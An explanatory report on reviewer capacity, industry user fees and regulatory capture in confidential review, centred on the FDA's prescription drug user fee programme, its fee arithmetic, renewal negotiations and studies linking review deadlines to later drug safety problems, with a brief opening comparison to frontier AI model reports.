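# Reviewer capacity and industry fees in confidential regulatory review, from the FDA to frontier AI

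## Why confidential review depends on the reviewer

In confidential regulatory review, a company gives a government agency evidence about a product's safety, and the agency judges that evidence without making all of it public. Drug and pesticide makers have worked this way for decades. In the 2020s, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, began to submit similar files. This report calls the full confidential file a dossier, although its name varies from place to place.

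A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal studies, clinical trial results, including individual patient records, and a description of how it makes the drug. In a newer, similar process for AI, developers that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice send confidential Model Reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They report on the safety and security of each model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The public mostly reads system cards instead, in which developers summarise their own tests.

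Secrecy keeps rivals from copying a manufacturing process, protects patients' right to privacy, and withholds a precise account of how testers got past a model's safeguards from anyone who wants to do the same. But it also limits who can check the work. When a laboratory publishes a finding along with its data, any competent outsider can rerun the analysis, and a doctoral student may catch two years later what the journal's referees missed. With a confidential dossier, company scientists choose the tests, run them and write up the results, agency staff read the write-up, and the checking largely ends there. If the staff overlook a miscounted side effect, or fail to notice that testers made too little effort to draw out what an AI model can do, nobody outside has the material to find the mistake. Outsiders cannot easily judge the staff either, since a careful approval and a careless one look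 much the same to them.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewer capacity means the staff, expertise, time, data and equipment an agency needs to check a company's dossier. The number of staff limits how many dossiers the agency can review at once. Reviewers need expertise to notice what the company left out, which is harder than finding errors in what it included. Time matters separately, because ten good statisticians with a week may do less than three with six months. Reviewers also need the raw data. With only the company's tables, they can check the arithmetic, but they cannot tell whether someone dropped patients with unfavorable results, or test runs in which a model behaved badly. Finally, they need equipment to redo the analysis, which for an AI model includes substantial computing power.

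Regulators can use money to build review capacity, but slowly and not always. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed economic regulators (the agencies that oversee industries such as energy, water and transport). Many had trouble hiring well-qualified people for certain posts, and more than a quarter needed the executive's approval before they could hire anyone new.

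Uneven capacity may also lead to inconsistent decisions. *Implementing User Fees in the Food and Drug Administration* (1990), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that approval times for the same generic drug varied considerably between manufacturers and reviewers. The report left open whether this was because reviewers differed in workload, skill and strictness or because some manufacturers submitted worse applications.

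Legal authority is separate from the capacity to review. An agency can have ample power to demand a dossier, order changes or keep a product off the market and still make little progress. In 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began the task of reassessing every registered pesticide against current science, but it repeatedly missed its deadlines. Congress eventually set up a nine-year programme with fees from the manufacturers, and the agency spent most of that money on scientific expertise and staff. Agencies can also leave their powers unused. Before the financial crisis, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the major investment banks calculate their capital with their own internal models and received new oversight powers in exchange. According to Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, it made essentially no use of those powers.

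Independence is the freedom to reach a conclusion that the company or a minister will dislike. The OECD distinguishes independence in law from independence in practice, which can be seen only in what an agency does. A well-staffed agency with strong powers may still lack independence, and a weak one probably loses some of it regardless of its legal protections, even if nobody has bad motives. Kwak cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who observed that an agency acting in good faith may depend on companies for information and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". The agency's lack of capacity then leads to much the same decisions as favouritism would.

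### Who pays the reviewer

Taxpayers have traditionally funded regulatory review through appropriations, the money a legislature grants an agency from general taxation. The main alternative is a user fee, which a regulated company must pay to fund the agency that reviews it.

Some agencies charge a fee for each application. At 1988 costs, the EPA's fees ranged from $700 for an amendment to $184,500 for the review of a new pesticide chemical. Other fees work more like a tax on an industry. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American national banks, bills them twice a year, partly according to their assets, even if they haven't requested anything from it. The GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, found that six of the ten regulatory fees it examined were charged at regular intervals. Regular fees bring in steadier revenue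 and can pay for work that no company would apply for, such as the FDA's campaigns on the dangers of tobacco. Agencies often combine the two types. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges by the hour for licensing and inspection and recovers other costs through an annual fee.

Among the 57 regulators that the OECD's *Financial resources* covers, half relied on fees alone, 28% on the national budget alone and 22% on a mixture. Regulators with mixed funding were the most likely to report being short of money over the previous five years (41% did). The OECD cautions that this is only a correlation, and the survey went out in January 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted many budgets.

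In another arrangement, the company hires and pays a private auditor directly, so the public doesn't fund the review. The auditor examines the dossier and reports to the company, the regulator or both. Companies have long had their financial accounts audited this way. A small regulator gains access to skills it could not afford to employ, but the company picks its own examiner unless the regulator makes the choice.

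### Fees and dependence

The argument for fees starts from what economists call the benefit principle, that whoever benefits from a government service should pay for it. A company whose drug wins approval gains the right to sell it and the trust of customers. When holders of nuclear licences complained in court that regulation benefited only the public, the judges answered that a licence is a benefit other members of society do not share. They added that if the licensees were right, no federal agency could charge for anything, since all of them exist to serve the public.

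The drug companies that later paid for review at first objected to paying. In testimony that the HHS Office of Inspector General quotes, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association argued that the law imposes drug review for the public's sake, and that the only private benefit to a company is permission to stay in business.

The practical argument seems stronger than the philosophical one. Per-application fees bring in more money automatically when applications rise, whereas legislators do not vote more money each time. The inspector general's report describes these fees as "demand signals", which measure the incoming work and help pay for it. A charge also discourages companies from filing applications they expect to fail. But application revenue can fall sharply in a bad year while salaries stay the same. An annual levy makes income steadier, but that income no longer tracks workload,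 and someone has to decide the total. The GAO points out that this total can determine how much regulation takes place. Companies that bargain over the size of a fee are therefore in effect bargaining over how closely the agency will scrutinize them.

One argument against industry fees is that an agency might hesitate to punish firms severely because they fund it. The HHS Office of Inspector General recorded this worry before the FDA had any fees for drug review, along with the opposite complaint that an agency might carry out inspections just to raise revenue. One precaution is to charge when a company files and keep the money whatever the decision. All four fee-charging agencies in the 1990 study did this, and none tied a charge to a favourable decision. Charging this way removes the financial reward for approving a given application, but not an agency's general interest in keeping its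 funders content.

How much this matters depends, I would think, on whether the payer can leave.

 

Before the financial crisis, American banks had some choice of federal supervisor, and Kwak describes the Office of Thrift Supervision as seemingly courting fee-paying "customers" with the promise of lax regulation. It even let one lender, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to make its books look healthier. Drug companies have no alternative to the FDA, but a company that hires its own auditor can switch to another the next year, which makes private audit the arrangement most exposed to the pressure to be lenient to keep clients.

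Funding a regulator through appropriations does not make it independent, and may only change whom it depends on. Nine in ten of the regulators in the OECD survey had their budgets decided annually, and the OECD regards the budget decision as one of the points where outsiders can most easily pressure an agency. Companies can also support legislators, who then press the agency through the committees that oversee it.

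### What counts as capture

Critics of fees fear regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. In his account, an industry supplies political parties with the votes and resources they need in exchange for things only the state can give, such as subsidies, barriers against new competitors and fixed prices. Voters mostly do not resist, because each loses too little to make it worth finding out. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

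Stigler's best-known test concerned trucks. By the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. Railways had reason to want strict limits where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. The limits tended to be looser where rail hauls were long, where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits the theory, but it shows who gained from the rules rather than how they came about. The argument also doesn't involve user fees, because the industries Stigler describes pay politicians rather than reviewers.

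Kwak argues that regulators can be captured without payment, through what he calls cultural capture. They more readily accept the views of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status and people in their social circle. In one of the supporting experiments, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of others. At banking agencies, the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it regulates, makes the two sides harder to tell apart. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. When a team from a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, an executive mistook a resident bank supervisor for one of the visitors. The supervisor replied, "No, I'm one of you." Confidential review plausibly makes cultural capture worse, because a reviewer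 can discuss the file with almost no one outside the agency except the company's own experts.

Cultural capture is hard to prove because people form beliefs for many reasons at once. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this difficulty in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars and journalists have diagnosed capture far too freely. They reserve the word for cases where an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately pushed for the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough, because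 agencies make mistakes and what suits an industry sometimes also suits the public. Carpenter and Moss doubt that even the old US airline regulator, perhaps the strongest American example, fully meets the last requirement.

They accept that such a high bar will miss some real cases. This drawback is more serious where the evidence is secret, but lowering the bar would turn every approval that pleases a company into evidence of corruption. They also say that capture varies in degree. When it is weak, the public gets less from regulation than it should but is still better off than with none, so it makes sense to repair the regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. The type most relevant to a dossier is what they call corrosive capture, in which companies get rules or enforcement loosened.

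Carpenter, in an essay for ProMarket, suggests measuring the public interest by what the legislature wrote into law, and complains that nobody has settled on the warning signs of capture. The tests above nevertheless translate into three things that an outsider can look for:

- Departure from a standard. The agency's decisions fall short of a yardstick that existed beforehand, such as the wording of the statute, its own guidance or the written conclusions of its staff.
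- A consistent tilt. The departures recur, and they favour the companies. One lenient decision shows little.
- Industry action. Records show companies working for the change, through lobbying, fee negotiations, private meetings or offers of jobs, before it happened and in a way that could plausibly have brought it about.

An understaffed agency can easily produce the first of these, and even the second, if its reviewers lack the time to find what companies have left out. It will often also delay good products, which companies dislike. Evidence of industry action distinguishes capture from a simple staff shortage, although an industry may also have lobbied to keep the agency understaffed.

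How much outsiders can see varies by agency. After the FDA approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' reports with the trade secrets blacked out, so anyone can compare the staff's conclusions with the agency's decision. When an agency publishes neither its findings nor its reasons, outsiders looking for industry influence have to start with lobbying disclosures, the terms of the fees and the reviewers' later careers.

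## The 1992 user-fee law and how it pays for FDA drug review

Until 1992 Congress funded the FDA's review of new drugs through appropriations, and the agency had too few reviewers. At the FDA's *Public Meeting on Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), Andrew Kish, an official who helps run the fee programme, recalled backlogs of overdue applications and long review times. Martin Makary, then the agency's commissioner, repeated a story from those years about companies that delivered their applications by hand because they did not trust the post. At the back of the warehouse, their staff could see boxes they had dropped off as much as a year before.

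The average review took more than 29 months, and 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby. The AIDS epidemic made such delays very hard to defend. Patients with few or no treatments demanded quick decisions. Kristy Lupejkis of PhRMA, a trade association of large drug companies, told the 2025 meeting that the patients' protests helped push the FDA, Congress and the industry to work together.

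Companies had objected to fees on principle, and also because they suspected the government would collect the fees and cut its own funding. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) addressed the second concern by requiring that fees add to appropriations and that the FDA spend them only on drug review. In return, the agency agreed to review drugs faster. By 1997, it was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications, those for drugs that promised a significant advance, within six. The law expired after five years, so all sides would have to agree to renew it. It has been renewed six times, most recently in 2022 as PDUFA VII, which runs to September 2027.

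The FDA planned to use the first five years of fees to hire about 600 more reviewers and support staff. In 2002 the GAO reported that the number of staff reviewing new drugs had grown by 77% in the law's first eight years.

### One application, from submission to decision

By the time a company applies to sell a drug, FDA staff have usually known about it for years. The company had to file its plans with the agency before the first human trial, and it will probably have met reviewers to discuss how to design the later ones. This early work is a large part of the job. Kish told the 2025 meeting that the FDA keeps track of nearly 12,000 commercial drug programmes in human testing each year and manages over 4,500 meeting requests, 58% more than in the 2013–2017 fee period. By comparison, companies filed 128 applications for new drugs and biological products in fiscal 2024. (The US government's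 fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.)

The company pays the application fee when it submits its dossier electronically. For the first 60 days, reviewers check only whether the dossier is complete enough to review. They look for missing studies, missing manufacturing sections and unreadable datasets. If the gaps are serious, the FDA refuses to file the application and the company has to start again. Otherwise the agency files it on day 60 and soon afterwards writes to the company about any problems it has noticed.

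For a drug with a new active ingredient, the goal date is ten months after filing under standard review and six months after filing under priority review. Filing comes 60 days after submission, so an application submitted at the start of January has a goal date around the start of the following January, or around the start of September under priority review. For most other new-drug applications, the ten or six months run from submission.

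A team then divides the dossier by discipline. A physician judges whether the trials show that the drug's benefits outweigh its harms. Toxicologists read the animal studies, and clinical pharmacologists study how the body absorbs and clears the drug, which affects the dose and the warnings for some patients, such as those with weak kidneys. Chemists and microbiologists check whether the factory can make every batch alike. Other staff work on the label and on how to monitor safety after the drug goes on sale, and a project manager keeps the review on schedule.

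The statisticians' work most clearly separates FDA review from reading a company's report. The company has to send data on each patient in a standard format, so the statisticians can rerun the main analysis. They compare the analysis with the plan the company wrote before it saw the results, to catch any change in the outcome measured or the method used. They also vary the company's assumptions to see whether the finding depends on them. Suppose a fifth of the patients on a new painkiller dropped out, and the company assumed they would have done as well as those who stayed. A statistician can count every dropout as a failure and check whether the drug still shows a benefit.

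Patient-level data can still be false, so inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics that ran the trials and compare the submitted data with the original patient records. Other inspectors visit the factories that make the drugs. The Chamber of Commerce calls manufacturing and facility problems a leading cause of rejections and delays, even for drugs with strong clinical results.

Around the middle of the review, the whole team meets to compare findings, and the project manager then tells the company about any significant problems. The FDA holds a late-cycle meeting with the company some months before the goal date. They discuss anything that could still prevent approval and the plans for any advisory committee of outside experts the FDA has decided to convene. If the company submits a large new analysis at this stage, the FDA can extend the goal date by three months.

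Reviewers in each discipline write their own review, a team leader combines the reviews, and a senior official signs the decision. The official can approve the drug or send a complete response letter, which lists what the company must fix before the agency will approve it. Either decision counts toward meeting the deadline. If the FDA misses the deadline, the drug is not automatically approved and the agency faces no penalty. The FDA aims to meet the deadline for 90% of applications and, according to Kish, typically does. However, it has been missing its deadlines for meetings with companies.

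### What companies pay

The FDA charges two fees under PDUFA. A company pays an application fee once, when it submits. It then pays a yearly program fee for each prescription drug product it has on the market, counting different strengths separately, up to five per approved application. The original law had three fees, including one for factories, but the 2017 renewal replaced them with these two. The current rates come from the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, its guide for companies that pay.

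| Fee | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual program fee, per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Many applicants pay nothing. Drugs for rare diseases (orphan drugs) are exempt from the application fee unless the company also seeks approval for a common disease. A small business can ask for a waiver on its first application, and the FDA can waive fees to protect public health or when they would seriously hinder innovation.

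The FDA keeps the application fee whether or not it approves the drug. After a rejection, the company can resubmit the same product without paying again, so the agency earns nothing extra by rejecting a drug and asking for another round. If the FDA refuses to file an application, it returns 75% of the fee. Annetta Beauregard of BIO, the biotechnology trade association, told the 2025 meeting that fees are "never tied to review outcomes".

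That is true of the application fee. The program fee, which supplies four-fifths of the revenue, is less straightforward because it is charged only on approved products. The fee is about $400,000 a year per product, but another approval does not increase the total the FDA collects, because the agency sets that total first and then divides it among the products. At fiscal 2026 rates, one more approved product would have cut every program fee by about $157.

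The FDA still needs the industry's cooperation each time the fee law is renewed, and critics have focused more on this dependence than on the fee for any single drug.

### From revenue target to fee

The yearly total is called the target revenue. The calculation starts from a base amount, which carries over most of the previous year's target, and the FDA then makes several adjustments:

- It adds inflation, which for this purpose mostly means the rising cost of staff pay and benefits.
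- It adds a sum for hiring and keeping specialist staff.
- Under the capacity planning adjustment, it forecasts the coming year's applications, meetings and other work, estimates how many extra staff they will need, and adds the cost.
- It raises the target if its reserve of unspent fees is too small, and lowers it if the reserve would cover more than 14 weeks of operations.
- It adds certain direct costs and a fixed amount for each year that Congress wrote into the statute.

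The fees follow by simple division. For fiscal 2026 the target was $1,556,038,000, a figure given in Joshua Kirk's *Update on 5-Year Financial Plans*, slides by an analyst in the FDA's finance office. Application fees have to raise 20% of it:

0.20 × $1,556,038,000 = $311,207,600

The FDA divides this by the number of full fees it expects, which it estimates from the average of recent years. An application with clinical data counts as one, and an application without them as half. One that the company withdraws before filing, or that the FDA refuses to file, counts as a quarter if the company paid the full fee, since the agency returns the rest. The published rate implies an average of about 66.5:

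$311,207,600 ÷ 66.5 ≈ $4.68 million

Program fees raise the other 80%, or $1,244,830,400. Divided among 2,815 fees, that gives $442,213.

For fiscal 2027 both rates fell, but by different amounts. The application fee fell by 1.7% and the program fee by 5.7%. Because both come out of the same target in fixed shares, a smaller target would have reduced them equally. The FDA must therefore also have expected fewer paid applications for each product on the market. If it again counted on 2,815 program fees, the target works out at about $1.47 billion:

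$416,857 × 2,815 ÷ 0.80 ≈ $1.467 billion

Application fees then have to raise about $293 million. At $4,600,753 each, that is just under 64 full fees, down from 66.5. This is an estimate, since the number of products changes every year. But the target was almost certainly well below the $1.634 billion that Kirk's slides had projected for 2027, because the FDA would have needed more than 3,100 program fees to raise that much at the published rate.

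Unspent money probably explains most of the difference. In fiscal 2025, when it lost many staff, the FDA collected $1.458 billion in prescription drug fees and spent about $1.36 billion. Kirk's slides projected that the carryover would reach $601 million by the start of fiscal 2027, enough for more than 22 weeks at the 2026 rate of spending. A reserve that large would trigger a cut in the target. A lower fee can therefore mean the agency failed to hire reviewers whom companies had already paid for.

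The application fee depends heavily on how many applicants pay it. Kish said that fewer than half of applicants paid in four of the previous five years, and that the fee would be about half as high without waivers and exemptions. Citeline's *How Math Errors May Have Cost US FDA Millions In PDUFA Fees* reports that the FDA undercharged companies by hundreds of thousands of dollars per application because it used out-of-date application counts. The FDA blamed staff turnover and a lack of written procedures.

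### Fees and appropriations

When the programme began, fees paid for 7% of the cost of drug review. By 2025, Kish said, they paid for 78%. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that year that fees of all kinds, including those on generic drugs and medical devices, bring in about half of the FDA's budget. The fiscal 2026 target for prescription drug fees alone was about 22% of the agency's $7.069 billion total.

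The Chamber of Commerce points out that by law, fees cannot replace appropriations. Two conditions in the statute, known as triggers, are supposed to ensure this. First, the FDA may collect fees only if Congress appropriates at least as much for the agency's salaries and expenses as it did in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. Second, the agency may spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of appropriated money on drug review, based on its 1997 spending and adjusted for inflation. Congress must also authorise the amount of fees in each year's appropriations act.

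The two triggers cannot force Congress to spend, but they discourage deep cuts, because a legislature that cut the FDA's budget too far would lose the industry's money as well. They preserve only an old level of funding, so appropriations need not grow with the agency's workload. Between fiscal 2021 and 2026 the FDA's fee revenue rose by more than 30% and its appropriations by about 2%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*. Prices rose much faster than appropriations, so the public contribution shrank in real terms while the triggers stayed in force.

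The arrangement protects drug review well, but the second trigger can also hurt the parts of the FDA that have no fees. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reports that the House of Representatives' proposed budget for fiscal 2026 was large enough to satisfy the first trigger. Agency staff still feared that they would have to cut work outside the fee programmes to spend the required minimum on review. Kish described the margins as tight.

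### Who negotiates the commitments

Congress sets the fees in law, but the deadlines and most of the other promises are in the commitment letter, which the FDA and the industry negotiate before each renewal. The letter has grown a great deal since 1992. The PDUFA VII letter contains 42 performance goals and more than 250 further commitments, including pilot schemes, guidance documents, public workshops and new types of meeting. Many of these help companies, and some, such as work on drug safety monitoring, help patients. All of them take staff time, some of it from the people who review dossiers.

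The talks for PDUFA VIII, which would cover fiscal 2028 to 2032, began with a public meeting in July 2025. Patient groups, doctors and others could speak there, but FDA officials did not answer questions. Negotiations with industry started that November. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists a steering committee and five subgroups, which covered review before approval, safety after approval, manufacturing, nonprescription drugs and finance. They met 57 times between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026. The FDA held separate meetings with patient and consumer advocates, health professionals and other members of the public, three of them in roughly the same period.

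Kish told the July meeting that the two sides go over every word, and that they discuss process and resources but never policy. The law requires the FDA to publish minutes of each session with industry, and Kish said the minutes would appear within 30 days. They summarize what each side proposed but give little sense of how hard anyone pushed. According to FDA minutes of one session, the industry wanted a faster reduction in the cap on the agency's reserve. The FDA replied that this could cut fees sharply in 2028 and then make the target climb rapidly afterward.

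The ban on policy seems hard to maintain. Much of the steering committee's early work concerned the FDA's own proposal for "America First" fee incentives, which would reward companies for testing drugs in the United States. That proposal has more to do with industrial policy than with reviewing dossiers.

When the negotiators finish, both the government and the industry have to approve the text before the final public meeting. Congress then receives a package that the companies have already accepted, and has a few months to pass it before the old law expires. Congress can change the package, but the timetable discourages it from doing so. In 2022 the president signed the renewal on 30 September, the last day of PDUFA VI.

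### The proposed terms for 2028 to 2032

The FDA released the proposed letter in August 2026, along with proposed fee changes that Congress would have to enact. The application fee would be halved if the application included data from at least one US-based phase 1 trial, the first stage of human testing, that began after 1 October 2027. Only companies based in the United States could get the small-business waiver. Companies would also pay new fees for some orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), a company that had avoided the application fee because its drug treated a rare disease would pay half the full fee when it first sought approval for a common one. It would be exempt from the annual fee only while all the drug's approved uses were for rare diseases.

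The discount for American trials would not necessarily make drug review cheaper for the industry as a whole. If the FDA still had to raise 20% of its target from applications, companies without the discount would pay more. Suppose half of the paying applicants in fiscal 2026 had qualified, and the agency had counted each as half a fee. The full rate would have risen from $4.7 million to about $6.2 million, and the discounted rate would have been $3.1 million. Applicants with the discount would have saved about a third, and the others would have paid about a third more.

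At the July 2025 meeting, Makary, speaking as commissioner, said he would like a broader reduction in fees. He called them a barrier for small companies, individual inventors and academics, but put a well-run programme first. The existing waiver already spares small businesses the fee on their first application. The proposal would cut base revenue by a net $48.3 million, about 3% of the fiscal 2026 target. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the reduction to about $56.0 million in administrative savings, partly offset by $7.8 million for additional posts. A contractor would look for further efficiencies, and if it found any, the FDA could reduce fees again from fiscal 2030.

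Such savings do no harm if they come from overheads, but cutting reviewers would reduce the agency's capacity to check dossiers. As a safeguard, the proposal reserves money to restore the programme's staffing to its fiscal 2025 level. The cap on unspent fees would fall from 14 weeks of operations to 12 by fiscal 2030, which would return money to companies sooner but leave the FDA with a smaller reserve for a bad year.

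The letter also provides for an outside contractor to study first-cycle review, the FDA's first full assessment of an application, in order to reduce avoidable rejections, missed goal dates and extensions. The contractor would examine applications from PDUFA VII and VIII, including the reasons for approvals and rejections, any extensions, and how well the agency and companies communicated. An interim report is due by March 2030 and a final one by March 2032. The Chamber of Commerce supports the study and complains that the FDA sends too many complete response letters (rejections) for drugs it later approves.

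Some of those rejections are surely avoidable, especially where a factory problem could have come up months earlier. The proposal addresses these with a meeting about manufacturing sites before submission and another after an inspection, when the FDA could also extend the goal date once, by three months. But a first rejection followed by approval can also mean that the review worked, because the company fixed a real defect. The study's stated aims do not include finding drugs that the FDA approved too readily, and a contractor who counts only delays and rejections will tend to recommend ways to reduce both.

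Public comments on the proposal closed on 16 October 2026. The FDA has to send the final package to Congress by 15 January 2027, and Congress has until 30 September 2027 to pass it. If Congress misses that deadline, the FDA will lose its power to charge the fees and have to pay most of its drug reviewers from its remaining reserves.

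## Review deadlines and drug safety: what the studies found

The 1992 law gave the FDA more reviewers and a goal date for every application. Any later change in the agency's decisions could have come from the extra staff, the deadlines, or the fees companies were now paying. Researchers have a fairly clear answer about speed, but they have argued about safety since 2008, largely over a few hundred drugs and a handful of withdrawals.

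### More staff, faster reviews

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) asked whether reviews got shorter because the FDA had more staff or because industry was funding them. They analysed 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000, including many years before the first fees. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than its source.

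The timing supports this, since the benefit of extra staff was visible several years before the fee law passed, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). If staffing had stayed at its 1980 level for two decades, the average approval would still have taken about 24 months. Carpenter described the tests for any further effect of the law as "unrevealing". Congress could probably have bought much of the same speed with appropriations if it had been willing to approve them.

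However, the 3.3-month figure cannot hold for large increases in staff. GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002) reports that review staff grew by about 1,000 full-time posts between 1993 and 2001. If every 100 posts had saved 3.3 months, the median approval time would have fallen by 33 months, which is more than the 27 months it started at. Later hires must have saved less time than earlier ones, or spent much of their time on new tasks.

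The actual fall in approval times was still large. The median for standard drugs dropped from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, and for priority drugs from 21 months to six. But for standard drugs with a new active ingredient, the median rose again, from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2000 and 2001, as more of these applications went through several rounds of review. In 1998 the FDA approved 54% of standard applications in the first round, and in 2001 only 37%. The FDA can meet a goal date by rejecting an application, and both the agency and the industry acknowledged that the goals were adding rounds.

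Some of the resources for the improvement came from other parts of the agency. Between 1992 and 2000, drug review gained staff, while the number of people working on everything else, including food and medical devices, fell from 7,736 to 6,571. GAO traced this decline partly to the fee law's minimum-spending trigger and partly to pay rises that Congress did not fund. As a result, the FDA inspected fewer device manufacturers.

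Large companies get faster approvals than small ones, which looks like favouritism. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) tested capture against other explanations using data on 766 new drugs. They attributed the advantage mainly to reviewers' familiarity with companies that had applied often, and to the FDA's preference for the first treatments for a disease. Familiarity can still involve capture, since Kwak's cultural capture works through it, but reviewers may also simply read a file faster when they already know the company's methods.

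### Approvals bunch before the goal date

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the effect of the deadlines themselves, using 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still awaiting approval, adjusting for staff numbers and the drug's manufacturer.

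For priority drugs under the six-month goal, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. It stayed high in the seventh month, then fell to a twelfth of its peak by the eighth. Priority drugs submitted before the fee law had no such peak.

Standard drugs provide better evidence because their deadline changed. Under the first fee law, the review goal was 12 months, and approvals peaked in month 12. After Congress renewed the law in 1997, the goal became ten months and the peak moved to month ten, a month in which few drugs had been approved under the old goal. That shift is hard to explain without the deadline. However, the drop in approvals after the new deadline was less sharp and could be due to chance.

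Carpenter and colleagues attribute the bunching to what the agency's overseers can see. Congress and the industry, which decide the agency's funding, notice a late decision at once, but a poor decision may not become apparent for years, if ever.

### Are deadline approvals less safe?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They found that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before the goal date had more safety problems once on sale than drugs it approved at other times. The 2012 study repeats the comparison over a longer period, with 337 new drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, and controls for the year, the disease, priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience.

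The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome in two groups. If 20 of 100 drugs later have a safety problem, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also drew more safety alerts. Companies stopped selling some doses or forms of them slightly more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

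The estimates are very imprecise. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. At the withdrawal rate GAO found for the 1990s, 337 drugs would include only about a dozen withdrawals, so a mistake about two or three of them could change the result substantially.

The FDA said the 2008 article contained such mistakes. Within a day of its publication, the agency announced that it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. FDA officials Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple sent the journal a reply. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, also pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date.

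If most approvals come near the deadline, as that remark implies, the comparison has a weakness, because the remaining drugs are an odd mixture. Some were approved early, presumably because the evidence was unusually clear. Others were approved only after a rejection, and so had a second review and often new data. Neither group shows how a typical drug approved near the deadline would have fared with another month of ordinary review.

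In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli report several clear errors in the 2012 paper's data and say it omits obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After correcting the data and adding more of these variables, they found a relationship that was neither robust nor statistically significant. Two of the three had signed the FDA's earlier reply, so they were defending their agency's record, although FDA officials are well placed to know when each review began and ended. Because there were so few withdrawals, a result could easily miss statistical significance even if the deadline does harm.

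Carpenter and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by matching each deadline drug with similar drugs approved at other times. Their results varied somewhat with the method, but deadline drugs did not have significantly fewer problems in any of their checks. In a 2017 *JAMA* paper, a separate team, Downing and colleagues, also found more safety events among drugs approved close to the deadline. This makes it less likely that coding errors explain the whole pattern, but it doesn't show why these drugs do worse.

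### Rushed decisions or hard cases

Suppose an agency approves 100 drugs in a year, 40 of them in the last two months before their deadlines and 60 at other times. Eight of the 40 (20%) and six of the 60 (10%) later need a serious new warning, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Two very different agencies could produce these figures.

At a rushed agency, all the drugs are equally difficult, and a full review leaves each with a 10% chance of a later warning. The staff skip a last check on the 40 deadline drugs, which doubles their risk to 20%. The result is eight warnings among those 40 drugs and six among the other 60.

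At a careful agency, reviewers skip no checks. Ninety of the drugs are ordinary, with a 10% risk of a warning, and ten are hard cases, with a 50% risk that no review could reduce. The hard cases take longest, so all ten end up near the deadline, along with 30 ordinary drugs. Those 40 drugs again produce eight warnings, three from the ordinary drugs and five from the hard cases. The other 60 drugs are all ordinary and produce six.

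| | Deadline drugs with warnings | Other drugs with warnings | Total with a longer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed agency | 8 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 10 of 100 |
| Careful agency | 8 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 14 of 100 |

Another month of review would prevent four warnings at the rushed agency but only delay the drugs at the careful one. Researchers cannot tell the two agencies apart by counting later warnings by approval date, even if the counts are accurate.

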